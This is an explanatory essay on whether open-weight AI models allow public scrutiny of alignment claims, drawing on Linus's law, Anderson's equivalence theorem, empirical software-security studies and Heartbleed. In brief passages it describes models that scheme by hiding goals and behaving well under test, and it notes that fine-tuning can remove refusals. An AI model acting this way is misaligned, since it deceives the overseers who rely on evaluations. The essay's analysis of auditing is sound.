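# Open weights and the many-eyes argument for public scrutiny of AI alignment

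## The many-eyes argument for open weights

Some developers of artificial intelligence publish their finished models for anyone to download. These are usually called open-weight models, because what is published is mostly the model's weights, a very large file of numbers. The many-eyes argument for the safety benefits of this practice is roughly that once the weights are public, independent people can examine the model, enough of them will do so, and together they will find out whether it is really disposed to behave as its developer says, so that everybody else can rely on the answer. The idea comes from open-source software, where the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", a maxim he named Linus's law.

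People scrutinizing an AI model look for misalignment, a mismatch between what the model is disposed to do and what its developer intends or claims. Whether the software maxim applies to AI models depends a good deal on what the developer releases.

### Weights, training and access

A language model generates text by arithmetic. It splits the input into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts them to numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and produces a probability for each token that might come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random. During training, a program shows the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. According to a lay explanation in People's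 Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), a large model has hundreds of billions of weights. The article describes one model trained on 36 trillion tokens.

People write source code line by line, and other people can read it, but no programmer picks the value of any single weight in a model. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) compares an open-weight model to a cake, since nobody can take a cake apart and learn with confidence what went into it and how the baker made it.

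Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on far fewer examples, to change how it behaves. Nobel and colleagues give the example of retraining a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics so that it writes in his style. Developers fine-tune models before release to turn a predictor of text into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some requests. Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model again to remove those refusals.

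Models differ in how much an outsider can do with them. The table below follows the scale of release options in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The examples in the last row come from *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026).

| What the developer offers | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No direct use | Flamingo (Google) |
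| An app or website | Use the model through that interface | Midjourney v7 |
| An API, a channel for requests from other software | Build the model into other programs | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| An API with fine-tuning | Adapt the model through the developer's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Weights | Download, run, study and alter the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with licence limits | Study the training as well, for permitted uses | BLOOM (BigScience) |
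| Weights, data and code, without such limits | Study, rebuild and reuse everything | OLMo (Ai2), Pythia (EleutherAI) |

An app or an API gives outsiders black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs. White-box access lets them read or change the weights and the model's internal activity, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A researcher can then alter one of those numbers and see what happens to the output. Some kinds of access fall between the two. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that certain standard safety measurements need only the model's probability scores, which some commercial APIs, including GPT-4's, did not give to developers.

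Closed models are those whose weights the developer keeps private. At the other extreme, open-source AI comes with its weights, code and enough information about the data for others to study and rebuild the model. People often say "open source" when they mean open weights, but the difference matters. Of sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none came with the account of its data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition. Licences can fall short as well. Nobel and colleagues note that Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

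### The open-weight models of late 2026

At the start of December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released on 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it about three months behind the best closed models on a common index. The strongest American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December.

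Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, listed GLM-5.3 from Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), Alibaba's Qwen3.8, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and an earlier Kimi model. A newer version of the DeepSeek model headlined Brand and Lambert's October round-up, *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (2026). American open-weight models include Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab; Nvidia's Nemotron models, which come with much of their training data; and Muse Glimmer, with which Meta returned to open weights in August, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models remain closed, so for their users the many-eyes argument can at most show what those companies ought to do.

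### What an alignment claim is

An alignment claim is a developer's statement about what its model is disposed to do, such as that it is honest, has no hidden loyalties, or accepts correction. Because a claim about dispositions also covers situations that nobody has tried yet, a record of good behaviour supports it but does not prove it.

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes tests of two alignment claims about the company's model Inkling. The first is that Inkling follows the company's model spec, a written statement of how its models should behave. Before release, the company had the firm Scale AI probe Inkling for violations. The second is that Inkling does not scheme, which would mean pursuing a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. The company had Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, look for scheming, sabotage and awareness of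 being under evaluation. The second claim is much harder to check, because a scheming model would have reason to behave well whenever it took itself to be under test, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell test settings from real use. This explains much of the interest in white-box access, since an examiner who can read the model's internal activity does not have to take its outputs at face value.

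Much of what developers publish about safety concerns something other than alignment. Thinking Machines Lab's main conclusion was that releasing Inkling would probably not add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models pose. This is a comparison of risks, chiefly of misuse, and it could be true of a badly aligned model if the existing models were no better aligned.

### The argument in six premises

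Proponents seldom spell the argument out. Stated in full, it needs six premises.

1. Access: the release exposes what an outsider needs in order to check the claim.
2. Relevance: the model that outsiders inspect is the one that people are in fact subject to.
3. Attention: enough competent, independent people look.
4. Detection: looking finds misalignment that is there.
5. Correction: what they find leads to change.
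6. Public knowledge: the results give people who are not experts good reason for belief.

The conclusion needs all of these premises, so the argument can be weak even when no single premise looks weak. If each premise had a 90 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all of them hold would be about 53 percent. This figure is only an illustration, because the premises hold to a degree, and to different degrees for different models and claims.

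Access is the premise that open weights come closest to guaranteeing, but gaps remain. Nobel and colleagues describe a model that overuses the word "delve", possibly because its training text contains a large amount of formal Nigerian English. Outsiders with the weights can confirm the overuse, but without the training text they can only guess at the cause.

An audit of an open model may not apply to what people actually use, since few people use a model exactly as its developer released it. Most use an app or product built on top of it. People's Daily Online describes a display manufacturer, BOE, that built its own industrial model on Chinese open models, and a Southeast Asian language model, Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, that is based on Alibaba's Qwen. An audit of Qwen does not cover the changes made in such a model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues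 (2026) warn that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. They also note that an unresolved flaw in a popular base model spreads to whatever people build on it, so auditing the base model is still useful even though it cannot show that those products are safe. The released weights may also differ from the model in the developer's own product. Axios reported that Meta promised in August to open the weights of "a version of" its Muse Spark 1.2, but having that version does not show outsiders how closely it matches the one Meta runs for its users.

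The many-eyes argument depends on attention from competent, independent auditors. A million people chatting with a model are not auditing it, and a developer's contractors may be competent without being independent. Cost further limits the number of auditors. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. They mean this as a limit on who can misuse the models, but a university group that wants to audit one needs the same resources.

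The analogy with software is weakest when it comes to detecting faults. A programmer who finds a bug can usually point to the faulty lines. A disposition to deceive, if a model has one, is spread over billions of numbers that no one wrote, and when an auditor finds nothing, the model may be sound or the audit method may be poor. Correction also differs. Someone who finds a fault in open-source software can often submit a repair for the project's maintainers to merge into the original. Nobel and colleagues argue that open-weight models have no real equivalent, so the finder may have to ask the developer for a fix.

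The premise about public knowledge concerns ordinary citizens rather than researchers. The other premises could all hold, with excellent researchers finding and fixing real faults, even if citizens had no way to tell that work from a press release.

### Who makes the argument

The best-known version of the argument is from 2024, when Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, released new Llama models with a statement comparing them to Linux, the open-source operating system that came to outdo closed versions of Unix. Nobel and colleagues point out that his safety claim was ambitious, because he used the software analogy to argue that open models would be safer than closed ones, when he could have argued only that their benefits outweigh some added risk. They agree that outsiders can attack a model, test it for bias and publish what they learn. But they object that, without the training data, outsiders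 can do only the kinds of testing that do not require knowing how the developer made the model.

Meta's position has changed since that statement. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). When Meta returned to open weights in August 2026, the reasons he gave Axios were mostly about power. He said, "I'm personally more worried about centralization" than about the risks others raise. That reasoning does not depend on anyone auditing the models.

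The scrutiny argument has other defenders. In 2023 more than 1,800 people signed an open letter, coordinated by Mozilla and Columbia University, saying that for AI safety "openness is an antidote not a poison". In November 2024 the same two institutions brought together over 45 experts in San Francisco for the Columbia Convening. François and colleagues conclude in its proceedings that openness can improve safety "by enabling independent scrutiny", and also by allowing decentralised fixes and more culturally varied oversight. By openness they mean transparent weights together with shared tools and public governance.

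Thinking Machines Lab made the argument about values in July 2026, writing that all models carry the assumptions and biases of the people who trained them, and that "open weights make those choices inspectable and revisable". That same month, 25 American technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against early restrictions on open weights. According to 杨's *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, the companies argued that closed models can also fail, and in ways outsiders cannot see. OpenAI added its name later, according to the headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*.

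The most explicit statement of the argument, and one of the most recent, comes from Tse and colleagues, writing in November 2026 for the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.AI. They list "independent scrutiny" as a benefit of open weights. They say outside researchers can audit a model for bugs, biases and "discrepancies between developer claims and actual behavior", and that release widens the pool of evaluators to include civil society, regulators and other developers. This is very nearly the many-eyes argument applied to alignment claims. Z.AI makes the GLM models, and several of the other proponents also have open models to promote. They may still be right, but evidence from people without that stake should count for more.

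### Permission to look

The main doubt is whether anyone uses the access that open weights provide. Terms such as "inspectable", "can audit" and "enabling" describe what people could do, not whether anyone competent has examined a given model for a given fault. In a famous case from open-source software, the Heartbleed bug sat in widely used security code for about two years before anyone caught it. Bengio and colleagues write that a wider pool of people able to study a model makes it more likely that someone will identify harmful flaws, "though this is not guaranteed". China's industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models, which People's Daily Online cites as a sign of their reach, but the figure does not show how many of the downloaders checked anything. Thinking Machines Lab names four outside organisations as testers of Inkling, but they had early access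 by arrangement with the company and did their work before the public could download the weights.

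## Linus's law in theory and in studies of software

Linus's law comes from *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* in which Eric Raymond tried to explain why the way Linux was developed had worked. In the early 1990s, Linus Torvalds sometimes released a new version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, more than once a day, with whatever bugs it contained. Most developers, including Raymond, thought this was a bad way to build anything large.

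### What Raymond wrote

The formal version of the law is more modest than the slogan. Raymond wrote that, given a large enough base of testers and co-developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone". He was referring to people who ran the program and worked on it, not to everyone who could have downloaded the code.

Raymond originally wrote that every problem "will be transparent to somebody". Torvalds objected that the person who understands and fixes a problem is often not the one who first finds it, and that "finding it is the bigger challenge". Raymond accepted the correction. With it, the argument depends mostly on detection, which is also where the comparison between software and AI models is weakest.

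Adding programmers to a project usually makes coordination harder, because each of them may need to talk to every other. Ten people make 45 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Raymond argued that debugging mostly avoids this problem, because people who hunt for bugs have to report to a coordinating developer but hardly need to talk to one another. A hundred of them therefore need only about a hundred lines of communication. He rephrased the law as "Debugging is parallelizable". Some of them will duplicate each other's work, but he thought the loss was small in practice, because with frequent releases everyone soon learned what others had already fixed.

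Raymond thought it mattered who the contributors were. Linux contributors had selected themselves by caring enough to use the software, learn how it worked and produce a plausible fix, and anyone who got that far probably had something to offer. Each newcomer also brought different tools and habits of perception, which raised the chance that a bug that was deep for everyone else would be shallow for that person. Wang, Shih and Carroll argue similarly in *Revisiting Linus's law*, their study of bug reports at Mozilla, that reviewers with different expertise and resources approach a problem differently and so are more likely to find more bugs.

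Raymond compared Linus's law to the way the averaged opinion of many observers beats the opinion of one observer picked at random. The comparison is slightly inexact, because averaging works when most errors cancel out, whereas finding a bug takes only one person who is right, however many others are wrong.

He also proposed a test, arguing that if the law were false, a system as complex as the Linux kernel, with so many contributors, should at some point have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs, and it had not. This is decent evidence about bugs that make a system collapse, but poor evidence about security holes, which can sit in a running kernel for years without causing problems until someone attacks.

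The word "enough" is a bigger difficulty. If any bug that survives for years can be blamed on too few people looking, then no bug can count against the law. Defenders sometimes fall back on this argument. *Understanding Linus's Law for open source security*, an article on the site Opensource.com, concedes that there "may never be 'enough' eyeballs on any code" and claims only that a stronger and more diverse community has a better chance of uncovering flaws. That claim can be tested, provided its defenders specify how many people, looking how hard, should find what share of the bugs.

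### A thousand casual readers or two experts

Suppose n people read a piece of code independently, and each has probability p of spotting a particular bug. They all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Readers | Chance that each spots the bug | Chance that somebody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 63% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 64% |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 95% |
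| 6 | 0.4 | 95% |
| 2,000 | 0.0005 | 63% |
| Any number | 0 | 0% |

The model supports Raymond in one sense, because as long as p is above zero, a large enough crowd gets as close to certainty as you like. But two experts do as well as a thousand casual readers, and adding four more experts helps as much as adding two thousand more casual readers. The row with 2,000 readers shows that doubling the crowd adds nothing if everyone in it looks half as hard because they trust the others.

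The case of p = 0 matters most for subtle flaws. Readers who do not know that a certain kind of mistake is possible will not see it, however many of them look.

Real crowds usually share some blind spots and not others. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that nobody in the crowd would recognise a bug of this kind, and that otherwise each reader has a one-in-a-thousand chance of spotting it. A thousand readers then have a 44 percent chance of finding it. Ten thousand have a 70 percent chance, and a larger crowd of the same sort can't do better, though one outsider with different training might.

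Unequal skill also makes headcounts misleading. If two of a thousand readers are experts, each with a probability p = 0.4 of finding a bug, and the rest have no chance, the crowd finds the bug 64 percent of the time. That is better than the 55 percent it would manage if everyone had the same average skill, so Raymond was right to value variety. But the crowd's chance of success comes entirely from the two experts, and removing the other 998 readers would not change it.

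*Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a textbook by the Linux developer Paul McKenney, gives an example of the law working. McKenney posted a patch, and before he had decided how to test it, someone replied pointing out several bugs. He took this as confirmation of Raymond's saying. He then asks how many of those eyeballs will really look at your code, and how many belong to people experienced and clever enough to find your bugs. He thinks that if his readers had known nothing about distributed filesystems, they would probably not have found all the bugs. He advises open-source programmers to write their own tests anyway.

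Bug bounty programmes, in which organisations pay outsiders who report security flaws, give some idea of how the size of a crowd affects how many bugs it finds. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues analysed 35 public programmes on the platform HackerOne in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016). They found that each researcher discovers only a limited number of bugs in a given programme, but that the total found grows faster than the number of researchers. This result favours large crowds, and they interpreted it as support for the theory that each person tests in a different way. But the causation could partly run in the other direction, since programmes with plenty of bugs to find attract more researchers.

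In the same data, discoveries fell with time roughly as 1/t^0.4, so the tenth week brought about 40 percent as many as the first, and the hundredth week about 16 percent. Bugs found later earned higher rewards on average, but the chance of finding one fell faster than the reward rose, so researchers sensibly moved to newly launched programmes. Some of the programmes, such as Twitter's, covered commercial services whose source code outsiders could not read, so a large group of outsiders can evidently be useful without open code if they are paid.

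### Anderson's equivalence theorem

Publishing code helps both attackers and defenders find flaws. In 2002 Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, presented a proof that under standard assumptions neither side gains more than the other. The result, which first appeared in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, caused some alarm among people who took it to mean that open code is never safer. The subtitle of Anderson's fuller version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, limits the claim to "an ideal world".

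The proof starts with a large program that has many bugs, some frequent and some very rare. If a bug causes failures at rate ε, the probability that it is still undetected after t hours of random testing is e^(−εt). Testing therefore removes the frequent bugs first. A bug that appears every ten minutes will be found within an afternoon, while one that appears once in a million hours will probably still be undetected after decades of testing.

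The program's overall failure rate is the sum of the surviving bugs' contributions. Anderson shows that over a wide range this comes to about K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code, so twice as much testing halves the failure rate. The formula is simple because rare bugs far outnumber common ones. In his model the number of bugs with failure rate ε is proportional to K/ε, and each contributes ε times its chance of having survived, e^(−εt). The ε and the 1/ε cancel, and adding up K·e^(−εt) over all possible rates gives K/t.

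If the source is closed, testers can only try inputs and watch what happens, and every bug becomes λ times harder to find. (Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems.) This slows defenders as well as attackers. The defenders' t hours of testing are worth only t/λ hours, so they leave more bugs in the program, enough to raise its failure rate to λK/t. The attackers, who are λ times slower, find those bugs at a rate of λK/t divided by λ, which is K/t, the same as with open source. If closing the source slowed only the attackers, their rate would drop to K/λt, and secrecy would clearly be better.

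Suppose that defenders test for 10,000 hours and λ is 5. If the code is open, attackers find flaws at a rate of K/10,000 per hour. If it is closed, the defenders' testing is equivalent to 2,000 hours with the source, so anyone who could read the source would find flaws at K/2,000 per hour. Attackers cannot read it, so they find flaws at a fifth of that rate, which is again K/10,000 per hour.

A company's own staff can read its closed code, but Anderson argues that a few dozen employees do the early testing and that tens of thousands of outside testers soon contribute far more, even if λ is as high as 100.

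The cancellation holds only when an attacker has to search for flaws. Anderson does not discuss flaws that users stumble on, but his equations imply that, for the same hours of testing, these make a closed system fail λ times as often as an open one. Users run into such a flaw equally often whether or not they can read the source, so nothing offsets the closed system's extra bugs. If misaligned behaviour in AI models appears in ordinary use, without an attacker provoking it, this part of the theory favours openness.

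The theorem assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, that the bugs are independent and identically distributed, that people find them at random, and that developers fix each one as soon as it is found. Anderson did not believe that real systems meet these conditions. He wanted the theorem to direct attention to where the assumptions fail, and he discusses fourteen kinds of failure, several of which bear on the many-eyes argument.

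Fixes are often slow. Anderson cites one account that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems only after the eighth report. Open weights also make fixes harder to deliver, because a developer who has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies.

Bugs are also often related, so finding one helps people find others. Banks had used a kind of security processor to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years without a reported break, mostly because few people outside the industry had paid it any attention. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

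People also do not search at random. Anderson writes that testing is boring and that volunteers generally want to fix only the failures that irritate them, so the dull parts of a system may get little attention from a community but a great deal from an enemy government. He concludes that the assurance we can have in a component "is a function of the amount of scrutiny that it actually gets". Motivation also matters, as evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than competitors or research students seeking glory.

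The number of users is a poor measure of how much testing software gets. When Anderson wrote, people were reporting about fifty vulnerabilities a year in each of Windows and Linux, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If use were equivalent to testing, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable than Linux. Anderson infers that Linux had better initial code, more effective testing, or both.

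Even a large group of diligent reviewers can miss the bug that a single attacker finds. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours on average to show up. An attacker, who needs only one bug, will find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about a thousand bugs, but there is only a one in a thousand chance that the attacker's bug is among them. An auditor who wants to establish that a system has no serious flaw is in the defender's position.

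### What studies of developers and reviewers found

In the best-known empirical test, from 2009, Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams, then at North Carolina State University, counted how many developers had changed each file in the Linux kernel of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 and checked which files had known security vulnerabilities. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times more likely to have one, according to the abstract in the Rochester Institute of Technology's list of Meneely's papers. When the two repeated the analysis with the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark added, files that six or more developers had changed were at least four times more likely to be vulnerable in all three projects.

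Meneely's 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, gives fuller figures for the kernel. The data covered 16 months of changes by 557 developers to 10,454 files, of which 284 were vulnerable. Among files with nine or more developers, 44.4 percent were vulnerable, compared with 2.9 percent of the rest. But the files with nine or more developers accounted for only 9.5 percent of all vulnerable files.

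This evidence against Linus's law is weaker than it looks. Meneely and Williams counted people who changed a file, and every change is a chance to add a bug. Their data leave out people who only read the code, the kind of scrutiny Raymond's slogan suggests. Newcomers may explain part of the pattern. A later study of the Apache web server by Meneely and colleagues found that a change was twice as likely to contribute to a vulnerability when its author was new to the code.

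Files with many developers differ in other ways too. *Evaluating a Suite of Developer Activity Metrics as Measures of Security Vulnerabilities*, an earlier report on the kernel by Meneely and Williams, shows that vulnerable files were on average much longer than the others (676 lines against 272) and that developers had changed them more often (13.7 times against 4.1). The correlation between a file's number of developers and whether it was vulnerable was only 0.14, slightly higher than the 0.11 for its length.

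The studies are also limited because they could count only vulnerabilities that somebody had found. If Linus's law is true, files that attract more attention should have more known vulnerabilities and fewer unknown ones, so a high count may be a sign that scrutiny is working.

A 2014 study by Meneely and seven colleagues comes closer to the question because it counted reviewers. It covered 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities found after release in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files that more developers had reviewed were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers accounted for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed vulnerabilities. In terms of the simple model, raising p seems to have helped, but raising n does not. Some of this could be an artefact,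 since a project may well send its most dangerous code to more reviewers. The result about experience is harder to explain this way, because dangerous code ought to attract experienced reviewers too.

In a 2015 paper on Chromium, Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan compared 374,686 ordinary bugs with 703 vulnerabilities. The two were only weakly associated, and the files with the most bugs for their size were not the files with the most vulnerabilities. A crowd of users that is very good at noticing crashes may therefore be little help in finding flaws that only an adversary would trigger.

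In *Linus's Law*, Favato, Ishitani and colleagues (2019) used software tools to scan code for flaws instead of relying on reported bugs. In seven popular Java projects, files with more contributors tended to have more flaws. In almost a hundred Python projects, the researchers used the number of forks (copies people make to work on the code themselves) as a proxy for the number of developers, and found no correlation with the number of flaws. They concluded that they had found no evidence for the law. However, the tools catch only certain kinds of programming flaw, and a fork does not mean that anyone has read the code.

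### Evidence in the law's favour

One large study, *The Corrective Commit Probability Code Quality Metric* (2020) by Idan Amit and Dror Feitelson, reports support for Linus's law. It measures the share of changes to a project that are bug fixes. Amit and Feitelson compared popular and less popular projects from the same organisation and found a higher share in the popular ones. At Google it was 27 percent higher. They reasoned that Google is unlikely to write worse code for its most popular projects, so the extra fixes probably mean that more users find more bugs. This is plausible, but elsewhere in the paper a high share of fixes is a sign of poor quality. Treating it as a good sign here requires assuming that the popular projects did not have more bugs to begin with. Popular projects may also be larger and change faster.

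Code review catches some vulnerabilities. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) reports 413 vulnerable changes among 267,046 review requests in ten open-source projects. But these reviews are an organised step before a change goes in, which is very different from strangers browsing published code. Research on formal inspections also has not settled how many reviewers are best. *A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016) cites one researcher who recommended only the author and a single reviewer, because meetings are hard to schedule, and others who found the number of reviewers and authors to be among the most relevant factors in how well an inspection performs.

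*How many eyeballs does a bug need?* (Datta, Sarkar and colleagues, 2014) examined whether more attention gets a reported bug fixed sooner, using 1,016 bugs in Android, Google's phone operating system, and the 73 developers responsible for them. Developers resolved their bugs about three days faster for each additional colleague they were linked to through similar bugs. Those who served as go-betweens for otherwise distant colleagues were slower, though that estimate is shaky. The model explained only 17 percent of the variation. The researchers also excluded every bug that took more than a year to resolve, because they assumed these had attracted little attention. This removed many of the cases that a sceptic about Linus's law would want to examine.

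### How long bugs last

Another way to test the law is to measure how long bugs last before they are fixed. When Linux developers fix a bug, they often add a tag that identifies the change that introduced it. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, used 20 years of kernel history to collect 125,183 pairs of fixes and the changes that introduced the bugs. The median time from introduction to fix was 0.7 years, but a minority of bugs lasted much longer and raised the mean to 2.1 years. About 13.5 percent lasted more than five years, 4.2 percent lasted more than ten, and the oldest lasted 20.7. The Heartbleed bug, at about two years, would have been close to the mean.

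These figures probably make the kernel look better than it is, because they leave out bugs that nobody has found yet. They also cover only the fixes that carry the tag, about 28 percent of the total. Few of the bugs were known security vulnerabilities, with only 158 records having an entry in the standard public catalogue.

The evidence is similar for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers emphasise security. *Is open source security a myth* cites Ozment and Schechter's finding that vulnerabilities in OpenBSD's original code had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. The article also quotes a sceptic named Levy, who asks "But is anyone reading it?" about open code.

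Qu's data do show that developers have become faster at finding bugs. They found 54 percent of the bugs introduced in 2018 within a year, and 69 percent of those introduced in 2022. Her figure for 2010 is zero, which is implausible for such an active project and probably reflects how rarely developers used the tag then. She credits the improvement partly to a larger number of reviewers, but most of the causes she lists are tools, such as Syzkaller, which tests the kernel with automatically generated inputs. Bugs lasted an average of 1.4 years in graphics code, which has dedicated testing of this kind, and 4.2 years in the code for CAN bus, a niche communication standard used in cars. In 30 percent of all cases, the person who introduced the bug also fixed it.

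Qu examined one 19-year-old bug in detail. A developer added it to the kernel's networking code in August 2006 while fixing a different fault. The mistake was a missing check, which let memory leak slowly, and the source code was public the whole time. Exposing the bug required running a particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes, and apparently nobody did so until 2025.

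## Heartbleed and what it shows about open code

Heartbleed was another missing check in public code, this time in OpenSSL, free software that much of the web relied on for encryption. Critics of the many-eyes argument usually bring it up first. Defenders have several replies, some stronger than others.

### The missing length check

On a secure connection, a browser and a web server use a protocol called TLS to encrypt what they send each other. Many web servers handle TLS with OpenSSL, a library of code that programmers can use instead of writing their own.

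TLS has an optional feature, the heartbeat, that lets either computer check that the other is still connected. One sends a short message and the other sends it back. According to *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, a request contains a type, a two-byte number for the message's length, the message itself, and at least 16 bytes of random padding.

OpenSSL's code copied as many bytes as the sender claimed to have sent, without checking how many had arrived. Suppose an attacker sends a one-byte message but claims it is 65,535 bytes long. The server copies that byte and the next 65,534 bytes of its memory, then sends everything back. The attacker cannot choose what those bytes contain, but can repeat the request as often as they like. On a busy server, the bytes might include users' passwords or the private key the server uses to prove its identity. On a test server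 set up by the internet company Cloudflare, one researcher needed 2.5 million requests to get the private key and another needed 100,000, according to Communications of the ACM.

The repair took a few lines of code. The new code adds up one byte for the type, two for the length field, the stated length of the message and 16 for the padding. If the total is more than the number of bytes received, it discards the request.

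Durumeric and colleagues estimate that between 24 and 55 percent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable. The range is wide because many sites fixed the problem before anyone could scan them. For the upper figure, the researchers found that 60 percent of sites supported heartbeats and counted the 91 percent of those that ran affected server software. For the lower figure, they started from the 33 percent of sites that offered newer versions of TLS, which OpenSSL had introduced together with the heartbeat. Netcraft, which surveys the web, found heartbeats switched on at 17.5 percent of encrypted sites, which used about half a million certificates. At least 44 of the 100 most popular sites were vulnerable.

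### One author and one reviewer

Robin Seggelmann, a German graduate student who had helped write the heartbeat standard, contributed the code as an unpaid volunteer. Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's four core developers, reviewed it, missed the same error, and added the code on 31 December 2011. It reached the public in version 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012, and the OpenSSL team disclosed and fixed the bug on 7 April 2014. Schneier (2014) writes in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* that thousands of large companies used the software for free between those dates, but "no one took the time to review the code after its release".

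OpenSSL had 429,699 lines of code to review, according to The Register (2014). Communications of the ACM cited a blog post by Steve Marquess, co-founder of the foundation that raised money for the project. He wrote that the foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations, earned the rest of its income from consulting contracts, and had never made more than $1 million in a year. He counted one full-time developer. Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, counts none and reports that the backlog of unresolved issues had grown to almost 1,500.

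### How Google and Codenomicon found it

Two groups found the bug independently within two weeks of each other. Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found it on 21 March 2014 by reading the source code. He later told a podcast that he had been doing "laborious auditing of OpenSSL", going through the relevant code "line by line", according to Kogonuso's *How Google engineer Neel Mehta uncovered the Heartbleed security bug* (2014).

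Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, found Heartbleed by testing the running program. Their product Defensics sends a system unusual inputs to see how it responds. The firm's chief research officer told eWEEK that the engineers were improving SafeGuard, a Defensics feature that looks for security weaknesses. Durumeric and colleagues date the discovery to 2 April, while Sovanto's Finnish account, *Heartbleed* (2014), gives 3 April.

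Codenomicon's method needs a running copy of the software but not the source code, so it would probably have worked on a closed library too. In the terms used for AI models, Mehta had white-box access, while Codenomicon needed only black-box access. Open source code gave Mehta the chance to find the bug, but the bug would probably have become public that April even if the code had been closed.

Two groups found the two-year-old bug almost simultaneously, which Mehta explains by a recent shift in attention. Researchers had found serious flaws in two other encryption libraries that February and March, and he wanted to know what state the rest were in. He also thought encryption had become much more important over the previous year. The cash-machine processors that Anderson describes came under scrutiny in a similar rush. Such attention follows the news, so a flaw can go unexamined for years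 if nothing draws people to that part of the code.

### Does Heartbleed refute Linus's law?

The simplest reading of Heartbleed is that the law is false. The code was public and widely used, and the error was elementary. Kaminsky (2014), a security researcher who knew Mehta, complained that finding such a simple flaw should not have taken years and "absolute heroism" from one of the smartest people in the field.

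This is a good argument against the slogan, but Raymond's fuller wording specifies a large base of testers and co-developers. OpenSSL had an enormous number of users but very few co-developers. Almost none of the users could have noticed the bug, because ordinary browsers state the length of their messages correctly and a vulnerable server answers those messages normally. Heartbleed therefore refutes the idea that popularity keeps code safe, but it is much weaker evidence about code that many people are working on.

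Another reading is that openness worked, because people found the bug and fixed it in public. Datamation argues that the speed of the response more than justifies Raymond's claim. Simon Phipps, writing on Meshed Insights, adds that closed development would have kept out many of the experts who came to help. Parts of the response were fast. The OpenSSL team released a repaired version on the day it announced the bug, and the 500 most popular sites had all fixed it within 48 hours. Google and OpenBSD also started their own versions of OpenSSL, called BoringSSL and LibreSSL.

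Most of the early work on Heartbleed was private. Google repaired its servers on the day Mehta found the bug, but waited eleven days before telling the OpenSSL team. Cloudflare also knew before the team did. Cisco and the makers of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, learned of the bug only when it was made public. There was a good reason for secrecy, since an announcement also alerts attackers. In traffic records from four sites, Durumeric and colleagues found no attacks before the disclosure, but they found attempts from almost 700 sources afterward, the first within a day. On 8 April someone used the bug to steal about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency.

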